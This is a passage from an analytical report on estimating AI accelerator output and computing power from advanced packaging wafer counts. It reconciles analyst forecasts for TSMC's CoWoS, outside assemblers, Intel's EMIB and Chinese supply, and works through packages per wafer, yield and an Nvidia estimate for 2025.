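These match the totals that Digital Citizen gives, about 1.4 million and 2.7 million, as closely as the rounded shares allow. A share of "9%" could mean anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, and that rounding alone puts the 2026 total between 1.37 and 1.53 million. Nvidia's figures for 2027, 1.2 million wafers and 45.6%, imply 2.63 million. This agreement shows that the numbers are consistent with each other, though all of them could still be wrong.

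DIGITIMES's total for 2027 is almost exactly the same as Morgan Stanley's once it includes packaging outside TSMC. In November 2026, DIGITIMES forecast demand for 2.165 million wafers at TSMC, or about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. DIGITIMES expected another 466,000 at ASE and Amkor, two companies that offer similar packaging, for a total of 2.63 million.

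Missing this would lead to a large error. Taking 20% of DIGITIMES's 2.165 million wafers gives AMD 433,000, which is 97,000 fewer than Morgan Stanley forecast. Taking 45.6% gives Nvidia 987,000, which is more than 200,000 too few.

Forecasts with matching totals can still disagree about each company's share. DIGITIMES said the 466,000 wafers at ASE and Amkor would be 5.5 times the 2026 figure, which implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026. In May, Chan and colleagues had expected about 275,000 wafers to go to companies other than TSMC that year. Some of the difference may come from changes between May and November, but a forecaster can't assume that the two sources divide the market in the same way.

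A share of chips can also be mistaken for a share of wafers. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that 85.8% of high-end accelerator chips will use TSMC's packaging in 2027. TSMC's share of wafers in the same forecast is 82%, partly because packages differ in size and the wafers also carry other products.

### Testing Nvidia's booking for 2026

According to Zuhair, Nvidia's booking of 800,000–850,000 wafers is more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026. If so, the total must be below 1.6–1.7 million. Several possible totals pass that test, but they give Nvidia very different shares:

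| Possible total for 2026 | Wafers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, rising from 70,000 to 106,000 a month | 1.06 million | 76–80% |
| TSMC, rising from 70,000 to 130,000 a month | 1.20 million | 67–71% |
| TSMC, rising from 70,000 to 140,000 a month | 1.26 million | 63–67% |
| Demand at all companies, Chan and colleagues | 1.48 million | 54–57% |
| 130,000 a month multiplied by twelve | 1.56 million | 51–54% |

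"Over half" would be an odd way to describe two-thirds or more, and it fits the last two rows much better. The booking may therefore include wafers at other packaging companies, which DIGITIMES mentioned alongside TSMC in its original report. Or someone may have multiplied a year-end monthly rate by twelve.

Chan and colleagues' figures support the first explanation. They expected Nvidia to need 875,000 wafers in 2026, with 680,000 at TSMC and 165,000 elsewhere. These parts add up to 30,000 less than the total, and the bank does not explain why. The reported booking is close to Nvidia's total across all suppliers. Two lower estimates are close to the TSMC part. UBS estimated 678,000, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, and Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* gives about 650,000, or roughly half of the year's production. Creative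 Strategies also noted that TSMC's 140,000 a month was a rate for the end of 2026, so the full year's output would be considerably lower than twelve times that. Interpolating to that rate gives 1.26 million wafers, of which 650,000 is 52%.

So about 650,000–680,000 is a better estimate of Nvidia's wafers at TSMC in 2026 than 800,000–850,000. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because Morgan Stanley's August figures imply about 750,000–765,000 Nvidia wafers at all companies, over 100,000 fewer than its May figures did.

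A customer's share is of little use without the total number of wafers. In July 2025 the bank expected Nvidia to take 595,000 of 1 million wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026 Nvidia's share had barely changed, from 60% to 59%, but its wafer count had risen by 47% because the total had grown.

A customer's share is only valid for the total used by the same source. For example, a booking of at least 800,000 wafers was described as "over half", but half of the 1.2 million wafers TSMC could process in 2026 is 600,000. When a source gives a share without a total, dividing the customer's wafer count by the share gives the total. If the source gives no wafer count either, the share can't be used in the calculation.

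## Removing other products and adding chips packaged elsewhere

Some of TSMC's CoWoS wafers carry server processors or network chips, so treating them all as AI accelerator wafers overestimates the number of accelerators, even if the wafer count is perfect. A count of TSMC's wafers also leaves out accelerators packaged by other companies.

### Server processors and switch chips

A server's central processor (CPU) runs its ordinary software and passes work to the accelerators. Newer CPUs have several small dies that exchange a lot of data, so designers have begun to package them the same way as accelerators. In January 2026, DIGITIMES expected CoWoS and related processes to spread that year to server CPUs and the switch and router chips that direct data between machines, according to 聯合新聞網's *CoWoS 與 SoIC 應用今年起大幅擴張 台積推進混合封裝 日月光借勢崛起*.

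The main CPUs to account for are AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. Morgan Stanley forecast 5.75 million Vera processors in 2027 and 6.75 million Venice processors, up from about 1.25 million Venice processors in 2026, according to *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs With 6.75M Units* (Mujtaba, 2026). The 2027 total of 12.5 million is almost half the number of accelerators that DIGITIMES expects that year.

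Nvidia's GPUs and CPUs use different kinds of CoWoS, which helps forecasters separate the two. The GPUs use CoWoS-L, while the Vera CPUs use CoWoS-R, whose interposer is made of organic wiring layers instead of silicon. In June, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use about 910,000 CoWoS-L wafers in 2027, according to Mujtaba. In August, the bank forecast that Nvidia would use 1.2 million CoWoS wafers of all kinds that year. The difference of 290,000 is probably mostly Vera wafers, although the bank may also have raised its GPU forecast in between. If the 910,000 figure still holds, treating all 1.2 million as GPU wafers would overestimate Nvidia's GPU production by about 32%.

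Switch chips are harder to remove. Broadcom sells them, but it also places TSMC orders for Google's TPUs, so a wafer figure for Broadcom may include both. Some switch chips may not be in TSMC's count. A Taiwanese broker's June report named Vera, Venice and Broadcom's switch chips as the three big packaging projects at ASE, according to UDN. Subtracting ASE's share of this work from TSMC's wafers would make the accelerator estimate too low.

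### AMD's 530,000 wafers

Morgan Stanley forecasts that AMD's use of CoWoS will grow from 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027. About half of the 2027 wafers are for CPUs, so this fourfold rise does not imply a fourfold rise in AI GPUs. According to Yang, the bank attributes the growth to demand for processors to run AI agents.

Dividing the Venice forecast of 6.75 million processors by that half, 265,000 wafers, gives an estimate of about 25 processors per wafer. At that rate, the 1.25 million Venice processors of 2026 would need about 49,000 wafers.

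| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AMD wafers | 130,000 | 530,000 | 4.1 times |
| Wafers for Venice | 49,000 | 265,000 | 5.4 times |
| Wafers left for GPUs | 81,000 | 265,000 | 3.3 times |

The split for 2026 is rough because the Venice forecast dates from June and the wafer forecast from August. If AMD used no wafers for CPUs in 2026, its GPU wafers would only double, from 130,000 to 265,000. So its GPU wafers probably grow two- to threefold.

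AMD's accelerators now use CoWoS-L, the variant for larger packages, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, a report on TrendForce research. The number of GPUs may therefore grow less than the number of wafers. If AMD got a quarter fewer GPUs from each wafer in 2027, a 3.3-fold rise in wafers would give about 2.5 times as many GPUs.

Some of AMD's 530,000 wafers probably won't go through TSMC either, because AMD plans to split Venice between TSMC and several other packaging companies.

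### ASE, SPIL and Amkor

ASE, its subsidiary SPIL (Siliconware Precision Industries) and Amkor are large outside assemblers, which package and test chips made by other companies. UDN reports that AMD plans to use ASE's FOCoS-Bridge, SPIL's FO-EB and Amkor's S-Connect for Venice, alongside TSMC's CoWoS-L. DIGITIMES calls such processes "CoWoS-like", and the 466,000 wafers it forecasts outside TSMC in 2027 are of this type. It expects ASE and SPIL to have a combined capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and Amkor 20,000.

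Most of these wafers should be for CPUs. TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and TSMC gives accelerators priority, so CPU orders are moving to the outside assemblers, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Adding the 466,000 wafers to TSMC's total and assuming ten accelerators per wafer would add more than 4.6 million accelerators to the estimate, most of which would really be CPUs.

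Outside assemblers package some AI chips. 聯合新聞網 reported that Amkor has worked on two Nvidia chips, first the H20 and later the GB10. A count of data-center accelerators should include the H20 but not the GB10, which goes into small desktop computers.

Nvidia may also be preparing to use SPIL more. An unnamed industry executive quoted in NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* said Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity there. Nvidia did not respond to the report, and ASE declined to comment. In June, Morgan Stanley said TSMC was the only supplier of CoWoS-L for Nvidia's AI GPUs. The new capacity could therefore be for Vera, for steps that TSMC hands over to SPIL, or for future GPUs. Only future GPUs would add accelerators missing from TSMC's count.

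Some packaging may soon move from round wafers to large rectangular panels, which waste less material at the edges. Powertech, another Taiwanese assembler, uses these panels. AMD has qualified a panel process there, according to RTTNews' *AMD Begins Production Ramp Of Venice In Taiwan* (2026), and DIGITIMES expects Venice to use Powertech's panels from the second half of 2027. A forecaster would have to count this output in panels or finished packages, since one panel isn't equivalent to one wafer.

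### Counting a shared wafer once

A package can start at TSMC and finish at an outside assembler. The first stage of CoWoS, called chip-on-wafer, ends with the finished wafer of interposers. The second, called on-substrate, adds the substrates. ASE is TSMC's main partner for the second stage, according to 聯合新聞網.

Suppose TSMC puts 100 wafers through the first stage and sends 40 of them to ASE for the second. ASE also packages 20 wafers of its own from start to finish. The correct total is 120 wafers. Adding TSMC's 100 to ASE's 60 would give 160, because the 40 wafers that TSMC sent to ASE would be counted twice.

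To avoid this, a forecaster can count wafers only at the chip-on-wafer stage. Knowing who did that stage used to be enough to assign a wafer to a company, but TSMC has begun to outsource it too. In December 2025, Wang and Kuo reported in *TSMC to expand CoW Orders in 2H26 as OSAT CoWoS-like tech rises* that more of these orders would follow in the second half of 2026. An analyst can credit an outsourced wafer either to TSMC, which took the customer's order, or to the assembler, which did the work, as long as every source in the calculation does the same.

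Current estimates may already count some wafers twice. In June, TrendForce (2026) cited investors who expected TSMC's "OSAT partners" (outside assemblers) to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's own capacity in 2026. DIGITIMES's figures imply about 85,000 wafers for ASE, SPIL and Amkor in all of 2026, an average of only 7,000 a month. Even allowing for growth during the year, a gap this large suggests that the two sources count different things. If the investors' figure includes work that TSMC subcontracts, adding it to TSMC's own capacity would cause the double counting.

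Double counting could spread to the United States. *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC and Amkor have signed a ten-year agreement to expand their joint work on advanced packaging in Arizona. Both companies could reasonably include the resulting packages in their figures.

### Intel's EMIB

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) connects dies without an interposer. Intel places small silicon bridges in substrate cavities under the edges of neighbouring dies to carry the densest connections. Ordinary substrate wiring carries the rest, as explained in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*. In CoWoS-L, by contrast, the bridges sit in an interposer that TSMC makes on a packaging wafer.

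A CoWoS wafer count does not include EMIB output. Intel makes EMIB's bridges on silicon wafers, but each bridge is tiny compared with an interposer, so one wafer can supply bridges for many packages. Intel also says it can use about 90% of a wafer's area for bridges, compared with roughly 60% for large interposers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*. Bridge wafers therefore can't be meaningfully added to CoWoS wafers. A forecaster needs the number of finished EMIB packages, or Intel's capacity to assemble them.

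EMIB comes in several versions. In standard EMIB, power has to travel around the bridges, which limits how much current reaches the dies above. EMIB-M adds capacitors to the bridges to steady the voltage. EMIB-T also has vertical connections that carry power straight through the bridges, which makes it better suited to large accelerators with the newest memory.

Cost is one reason for designers to switch from CoWoS to EMIB. Bernstein analysts estimate that EMIB costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900–1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. But the density of wiring in the substrate limits EMIB's performance. TrendForce also expects CoWoS-L to remain the main process for AI chips through 2028 because it is more mature and has better yields.

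Amazon could be one of the first to use EMIB for an accelerator in volume. DIGITIMES expects some of its Trainium3 chips to use EMIB-M in the first half of 2027, and Google's TPU v9 to use EMIB-T in 2028, according to UDN. TrendForce was more cautious, saying in September that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was still testing the technology. In early December, Intel named AWS, Microsoft and the network equipment maker Cisco as EMIB customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. Cisco's inclusion suggests that a count of EMIB packages would also have to exclude products other than accelerators.

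Intel plans to increase EMIB-T production quickly in 2027 and to spend $2.7 billion on packaging capacity in Malaysia over 2027 and 2028. Customers have finished their first EMIB-T designs, a step called tape-out, but Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* notes that tape-out is not mass production. 聯合新聞網 reported that Intel has begun a first production run of one very large EMIB-T package, but did not say how many Intel will make.

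EMIB will probably be a small correction to the world total in 2027, but it could matter for estimates of Amazon's production. DIGITIMES forecasts that Amazon will ship 2.55 million accelerators that year. If a tenth of them used EMIB, a CoWoS count would miss 255,000 accelerators, or 1% of the world total. Amazon might also book fewer CoWoS wafers because of the switch, and a forecaster who didn't know about EMIB could mistake that for a fall in production.

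### China's domestic packaging

Chips from Chinese companies are the larger omission. Huawei, the chip designer Cambricon and several Chinese cloud companies are increasing production of accelerators that use logic dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC and packaging from Chinese assemblers. One of those assemblers is SJSemi, which focuses on domestic demand, according to ohsem.me's *tech forum 2025 asics packaging and hbm reshape the ai chip race* (2025).

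DIGITIMES expects this Chinese supply chain to account for 14.1% of the world's high-end cloud AI accelerators in 2027, according to udn. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) puts the total for all companies at 25.951 million, so 14.1% is about 3.66 million. Huawei accounts for 2.1 million of these, up 75% in a year, which leaves about 1.56 million for the others. Even an accurate estimate based on TSMC's capacity would leave out all of these accelerators.

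### What DIGITIMES's 85.8% includes

By November, DIGITIMES had rounded its forecast for 2027 to 26 million accelerators and estimated that 85.8% of them would use TSMC's packaging. Together with the 14.1% for China, that leaves 0.1%, or about 26,000 accelerators, and at most about 52,000 after allowing for rounding. That is only 2% of Amazon's forecast shipments, so the estimate allows for very few of the Trainium3 chips that DIGITIMES itself expects to use EMIB.

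DIGITIMES's figures for manufacturing processes suggest an explanation. According to udn, DIGITIMES expects 75.4% of accelerators to use TSMC's 3 nm process, 6.6% its 2 nm process and 3.8% its 4 nm process. These add up to 85.8%, the same as the packaging share. The two shares would match if TSMC packaged every accelerator whose logic dies it made. But Amazon's EMIB chips would have TSMC dies and Intel packaging, so the packaging share should be smaller.

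DIGITIMES may have assumed that whoever makes the logic dies also packages them, or it may expect too few EMIB accelerators in 2027 to change the rounded figures. The published figures don't show which. The safest reading is that 85.8% of accelerators have logic dies from TSMC, and that TSMC packages at most that share.

### Accelerators per wafer

DIGITIMES's forecasts also allow a crude check on the packaging formula. TSMC's 85.8% of 26 million is about 22.3 million accelerators, and DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million of TSMC's CoWoS wafers in 2027:

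22.3 million ÷ 2.165 million = 10.3 accelerators per wafer

This is too low as an estimate of how many accelerators a wafer yields, because some of the wafers carry CPUs. Morgan Stanley's figures imply about 555,000 wafers for processors in 2027: 265,000 for Venice and the 290,000 that Nvidia apparently won't use for GPUs. They don't show how many of these TSMC will process. If all 466,000 CoWoS-like wafers at the outside assemblers are for CPUs, 89,000 remain at TSMC. The quotient changes a good deal depending on the split:

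| Assumption | Wafers in the calculation | Accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| No CPU wafers removed | 2.165 million | 10.3 |
| 89,000 CPU wafers at TSMC | 2.076 million | 10.7 |
| Half of the 555,000 at TSMC | 1.888 million | 11.8 |
| All 555,000 at TSMC | 1.610 million | 13.8 |
| Outside wafers added by mistake | 2.631 million | 8.5 |

The most likely answer is near 11, because TSMC favours accelerators and the assemblers are expanding largely to package CPUs. The last row shows the result of mistakenly pairing the combined wafer total with an accelerator count that covers only TSMC. EMIB has little effect by comparison, since removing 255,000 Trainium3 chips from the 22.3 million would lower the first quotient by only about 1%.

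Even a quotient of 11 is an average over Nvidia's large GPUs and many smaller custom chips. It can show that a wafer total is badly wrong, but applying it to one designer's wafers could give a very poor estimate of that designer's output.

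## Turning wafers into finished chips and computing power

Once a forecaster knows how many wafers a designer has for accelerators, the packaging formula multiplies that number by packages per wafer and packaging yield to give the number of finished accelerators. Multiplying the number of accelerators by each chip's rated speed gives their total computing power.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

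For rectangular interposers of area A on a round wafer of diameter d, a common approximation for the number of packages is:

N ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term, the wafer's area divided by the interposer's area, is the number of packages that would fit if no area were wasted. The second term subtracts the packages lost at the edge, one for every length of the interposer's diagonal along the wafer's circumference. The interposer is assumed to be square, so its diagonal is √(2A).

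On a 300 mm wafer, two illustrative sizes give:

1,600 mm²: 44.2 − 16.7 = 27.5, or about 27 packages

2,800 mm²: 25.2 − 12.6 = 12.6, or about 13 packages

The second interposer has 1.75 times the area of the first, but fewer than half as many fit on a wafer because larger interposers waste more space at the edge. The wasted share is the second term divided by the first, or 2√(2A)/d, which is 38% for the smaller interposer and 50% for the larger one.

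The formula leaves out the outermost few millimetres of the wafer, which TSMC can't use, and the gaps TSMC needs between interposers to cut them apart. Both lower the count. If the unusable edge is 3 mm wide, for example, the two results fall to about 26 and 12.

Third, the formula leaves out the actual layout, which can raise the count. The wafer fits 32 squares of 40 × 40 mm (1,600 mm² each) in rows of 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4. It fits 16 rectangles of 50 × 56 mm (2,800 mm² each) in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The formula's result can therefore be about a fifth too low. Real counts also change in jumps, because making an interposer a millimetre wider can remove several packages at once.

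### Published figures

Chip designers and TSMC don't disclose packages per wafer, so all available figures are estimates. Epoch AI lays out each accelerator's logic dies and HBM stacks, estimates the size of the interposer they need, and works out how many interposers fit on a wafer. Chan and colleagues give figures for each of the main accelerators of 2026 but don't explain how they got them.

The table compares the available figures with the formula. The area includes only the logic dies and the HBM stacks, at 121 mm² per stack, so the real interposer must be larger.

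| Accelerator | Logic and HBM area | Formula | Estimate | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1,540 mm² | 29 | 27 | Chan and colleagues, for the H200 |
| B200 and B300 | 2,668 mm² | 14 | 14 | Chan and colleagues, for the B300 |
| Rubin | 2,668 mm² | 14 | 8 | Chan and colleagues |
| TPU v7 | 2,368 mm² | 16 | 16 | Chan and colleagues |
| TPU v6e | – | – | about 30 | Implied by Epoch AI |
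| Trainium2 | – | – | about 25 | Implied by Epoch AI |
| Trainium3 | 1,884 mm² | 22 | 17 | Chan and colleagues |

The figures for the TPU v6e and Trainium2 come from dividing Epoch AI's chip counts by its wafer counts. Epoch's January 2026 sales data show 2.35 million TPUs for 2025, and it estimates that Google used 81,000 wafers that year, which gives 29 chips per wafer. The true average is probably a little higher, because the sales data stop in early November. The average also covers several TPU versions, though 87% of the chips were v6e.

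For Trainium2, Epoch AI's 2025 wafer total for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon leaves about 47,000 wafers for Amazon after subtracting the other three companies' shares. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's quarterly volumes rose from 210,000 to 335,000 chips during the year. Allowing for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, Amazon's wafers yielded about 1.2 million chips, or 25 per wafer. But Chan and colleagues estimate that Amazon used at least 60,000 wafers in 2025, which would mean at most 20 chips per wafer.

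Epoch AI's 187,000 Nvidia wafers for 2024 correspond to about 4 million Hopper GPUs and 550,000 B200s, including some that Nvidia had not yet sold. At 14 per wafer, the B200s would need about 40,000 wafers. The remaining wafers would each hold about 27 Hoppers, which matches Chan and colleagues' figure for the H100. This match shows that the two sources make similar assumptions, but it doesn't measure TSMC's output, because Epoch AI calculated its wafer count from its own packages-per-wafer estimates.

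The formula closely matches the published figure for Blackwell partly by luck, because two errors cancel. Leaving out the gaps between parts makes the estimate too high, while the formula overstates the loss at the wafer's edge, which makes it too low. SemiAnalysis expected Blackwell to be the first major high-volume product to use CoWoS-L. If it is also the 3.5-reticle product that TSMC has been making since 2024, its interposer measures about 3,000 mm², and the formula gives only 11 per wafer.

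They don't cancel for Rubin. Chan and colleagues list the same logic area and number of HBM stacks for Rubin as for the B300, but give only 8 packages per wafer. By the formula, that would mean an interposer of about 3,700 mm². Other dies in the package and larger memory stacks may account for the extra space. Using Blackwell's 14 packages per wafer for Rubin would overestimate production by 75%.

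Some published figures are hard to reconcile. Chan and colleagues estimate that a wafer holds 20 of Google's TPU v8t chips but only 16 of its TPU v7 chips, although the listed parts of the two chips cover almost the same area. If a wafer also holds only 16 v8t chips, their forecast of 800,000 v8t chips from 40,000 wafers is 25% too high.

A company's average number of GPUs per wafer may not match that of any of its products. The Swiss bank UBS estimated 678,000 wafers and more than 7.4 million GPUs for Nvidia in 2026, according to Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足*. That is about 10.9 GPUs per wafer, between the figures for Rubin and the B300. Chan and colleagues' forecast also gives 10.9 if the wafer count includes Nvidia's CPUs and other products, but 13.2 if it includes only GPUs.

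### Packaging yield

TSMC tests logic dies before packaging and discards the bad ones. A package can still fail because of a fault in the interposer, a poor connection or damage during assembly. Each failure wastes good dies and memory as well as space on the packaging wafer.

Suppose a designer needs 1,000 working B200s and the packaging yield is 80%. TSMC has to start 1,250 packages, containing 2,500 logic dies and 10,000 HBM stacks. The 250 failures destroy 500 good dies and 2,000 good stacks. Packaging yield therefore matters even when TSMC has plenty of packaging capacity. If HBM supply limits production, for example, each failed B200 wastes eight scarce stacks.

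Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95–99% for CoWoS-S and applies the same range to Amazon's Trainium chips. However, TechSearch International (2025), a packaging research firm, lists Trainium2 under CoWoS-R, the variant with an organic interposer. The range may not hold for that process.

CoWoS-L had more yield problems at first. In a study of the B200's manufacturing cost, Epoch AI used a yield range of 65–95%, or 9 to 13 working B200s from a wafer with 14 packages. According to Epoch AI, a change to one of the masks, the patterns used in manufacturing, had fixed the yield problem by late 2024. Yields improved further in 2025, but Epoch AI still assumes they were lower than for CoWoS-S. TSMC has since reported yields above 98% for even larger packages, which suggests that 65% is now far too low for a mature product, though a new package design could still start with a low yield.

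Forecasters can easily mistake the yield of logic dies for the yield of packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 40–70% of the B200's logic dies work, but that figure applies to calculations of logic wafers. Using 60% as the packaging yield would wrongly reduce the estimate from 14 packages per wafer to 8.4, because the bad dies never reach packaging.

An analyst can also deduct yield twice by mistake. Chan and colleagues multiply 390,000 wafers by 14 packages per wafer to get 5.46 million B300s, with no separate deduction for failures. Either they ignore packaging yield or their 14 counts only working packages. If the 14 already excludes failures, applying a 95% yield would make the estimate 5% too low.

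### From packages to computing power

Epoch AI converts accelerators into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speeds. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800. The two methods give the same ratio when they use the same 8-bit speeds.

The next table uses the ratios in Epoch AI's sales data. These ratios apply to whole packages, which matters for Blackwell because Nvidia has sometimes counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. The last column assumes that every package works.

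| Accelerator | Packages per wafer | H100-equivalents per package | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 27 | 1.00 | 27 |
| H20 | 27 | 0.15 | 4 |
| B300 | 14 | 2.53 | 35 |
| TPU v6e | 30 | 0.93 | 28 |
| TPU v7 | 16 | 2.33 | 37 |
| Trainium2 | 25 | 0.67 | 17 |

The H20 is a Hopper GPU that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules. If its interposer is the same size as the H200's, as assumed in the table, a wafer of H20s provides about a seventh of the computing power of a wafer of H200s. Counting packaging wafers does not capture this difference.

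Now suppose Nvidia has 10,000 wafers and can use them for either H200s or B300s, with a yield of 97% for the H200 and 90% for the B300:

H200: 10,000 × 27 × 0.97 = 262,000 accelerators, or 262,000 H100-equivalents

B300: 10,000 × 14 × 0.90 = 126,000 accelerators, or 319,000 H100-equivalents

Using the same wafers for B300s instead of H200s cuts the number of accelerators by 52% but raises total computing power by 22%. If fewer than 74% of the B300 packages worked, the H200s would provide more computing power. Epoch AI's range for early CoWoS-L yields includes values below 74%.

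The area of logic dies on a wafer changes little with the larger packages. It is about 22,000 mm² for the H200 and 23,800 mm² for the B300, an increase of only 8%. Most of the gain in computing power per wafer therefore comes from the greater speed of each square millimetre. Dean projected that Rubin would be about six times as fast as the H100, and attributed a factor of 2.4 to larger dies and 2.5 to better performance per unit of area. Only 8 Rubin packages fit on a wafer, so Rubin has to be at least 4.4 times as fast as the H100 to match the B300's computing power per wafer, which it would easily do at Dean's projected speed.

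Nvidia's unit sales and the computing power it sells have already moved in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 1.21 million AI GPUs in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 15%. Over the same period, the computing power it sold rose by 92%, from 1.24 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents, as Blackwell replaced Hopper.

An estimate of computing power can also be far off even when the chip count is nearly right. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that raised its estimate of TPU units by 5% but their computing power by 36%, because Google had moved to more advanced versions faster than Epoch AI had assumed.

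The trade-off between two chips depends on which input is scarce. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, considered a shortage of HBM. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight, so making 100,000 H200s for China would mean 75,000 fewer B200s. The report estimated that the lost B200s would have had, in total, 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s.

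If packaging is the scarce input instead, 100,000 H200s take up about 3,700 wafers that could otherwise hold 52,000 B200s, with about 1.3 times the H200s' total computing power. This assumes TSMC can switch the wafers from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L. American buyers therefore lose less computing power when packaging is the limit than when memory is.

IFP's figures also imply that a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, compared with 2.5 in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's average may be slightly high, because Epoch AI counts the less powerful B100 together with the B200.

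### Which errors matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much a plausible error in each would change the final estimate. The last column shows how much larger the estimate would be at one end of the input's range than at the other.

| Input | Example of a plausible range | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Packages per wafer, if the product is uncertain | 8 for Rubin, 14 for the B300 | 75% |
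| Packaging yield of a new process | 65–95% | 46% |
| Wafers used for other products | 910,000 or 1.2 million Nvidia GPU wafers in 2027 | 32% |
| Designer's wafers | 650,000–850,000 for Nvidia in 2026 | 31% |
| TSMC's total wafers | 1.06–1.26 million in 2026 | 19% |
| H100-equivalents per package | 2.27–2.53 for the B200 | 11% |
| Packages per wafer, if the product is known | 27–29 for the H200 | 7% |
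| Packaging yield of a mature process | 95–99% | 4% |

Some errors affect only some estimates. A forecaster who has a wafer count for the designer doesn't need TSMC's total, and the error in the H100 ratio affects only estimates of computing power. The ranking assumes that packaging is the binding constraint.

Uncertainty about the product comes first partly because future designs can change. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was rumoured to have four GPU dies and 16 HBM stacks. But Commercial Times reported that TSMC was planning for two dies, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). A four-die version with dies as large as Rubin's and HBM stacks of the usual size would need more than 5,300 mm², so the formula gives only about four packages per wafer.

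Assuming the wrong chip usually causes a smaller error in estimated computing power than in the estimated number of chips, because larger packages tend to contain faster chips. For example, assuming that a wafer of TPU v7s holds v6es would make the number of chips 88% too high but the computing power only about 25% too low.

The largest errors account for most of the total uncertainty. If errors are independent, the combined error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 15% in the designer's wafer count, 7% in packages per wafer and 4% in yield combine to about 17%. Halving the wafer count error reduces the total to 11%, while knowing the yield exactly would barely reduce the total. For a mature product, a forecaster therefore gains more from checking the wafer count than from refining the yield.

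## A full estimate for Nvidia, with timing and inventory

Nvidia is the best company for testing the method because it uses more CoWoS than anyone else, almost all its AI GPUs go through TSMC, and its chief executive has given a shipment count to compare with the result. The estimate below covers 2025, when TSMC was packaging both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs for Nvidia.

### Choosing a wafer count

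In March 2025 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo (2025), in *I conducted an industry survey on TSMC and Nvidia*, put Nvidia's orders at TSMC for the year at about 370,000 CoWoS wafers. He said the orders had hardly changed since late 2024 and that a few percent either way was normal. Other sources give or imply higher numbers:

| Source | Nvidia's wafers for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kuo | about 370,000 |
| Market rumours, according to Kuo | over 400,000, cut to 380,000 |
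| A 63% share of TSMC's 645,000 | 406,000 |
| DIGITIMES Research | 380,000 of CoWoS-L alone |
| UBS, implied | about 485,000 |

The 63% share comes from SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025), and the 645,000 is TSMC's interpolated total capacity for 2025. The UBS figure is worked backwards from Zuhair's report that the bank's 678,000 wafers for 2026 were almost 40% more than in 2025.

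UBS's number is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 183,000 wafers in 2025. Adding UBS's 485,000 for Nvidia gives 668,000, which is more than TSMC's estimated capacity even before counting any other customer.

The DIGITIMES Research figure has a similar problem, because the 380,000 is a forecast of Nvidia's demand, which TSMC could not have fully met. In *Global CoWoS and CoWoS-like packaging capacity demand to surge 113% on year*, Weng expected CoWoS-L to make up 54.6% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by the fourth quarter of 2025. Even if CoWoS-L had held that share all year, TSMC could have processed only about 352,000 CoWoS-L wafers for all its customers.

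Kuo thought the rumours of a cut came from people who had overestimated either Nvidia's orders or TSMC's capacity. He also said that Nvidia had moved up its switch from the B200 to the B300, and that some observers mistook the changed production plan for a cut in orders. TrendForce instead described the adjustment as a correction after customers had booked more capacity than they needed. Under either explanation, the larger numbers were never a good guide to output, so the central case uses 370,000 wafers, the low case 360,000 and the high case 406,000.

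### Dividing the wafers between Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper GPUs use CoWoS-S and Blackwell GPUs use CoWoS-L, so dividing the wafers by process also divides them by generation. According to The Catalyst Online, Jensen Huang said in January 2025 that Nvidia was still making Hoppers and would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, but he didn't say how fast.

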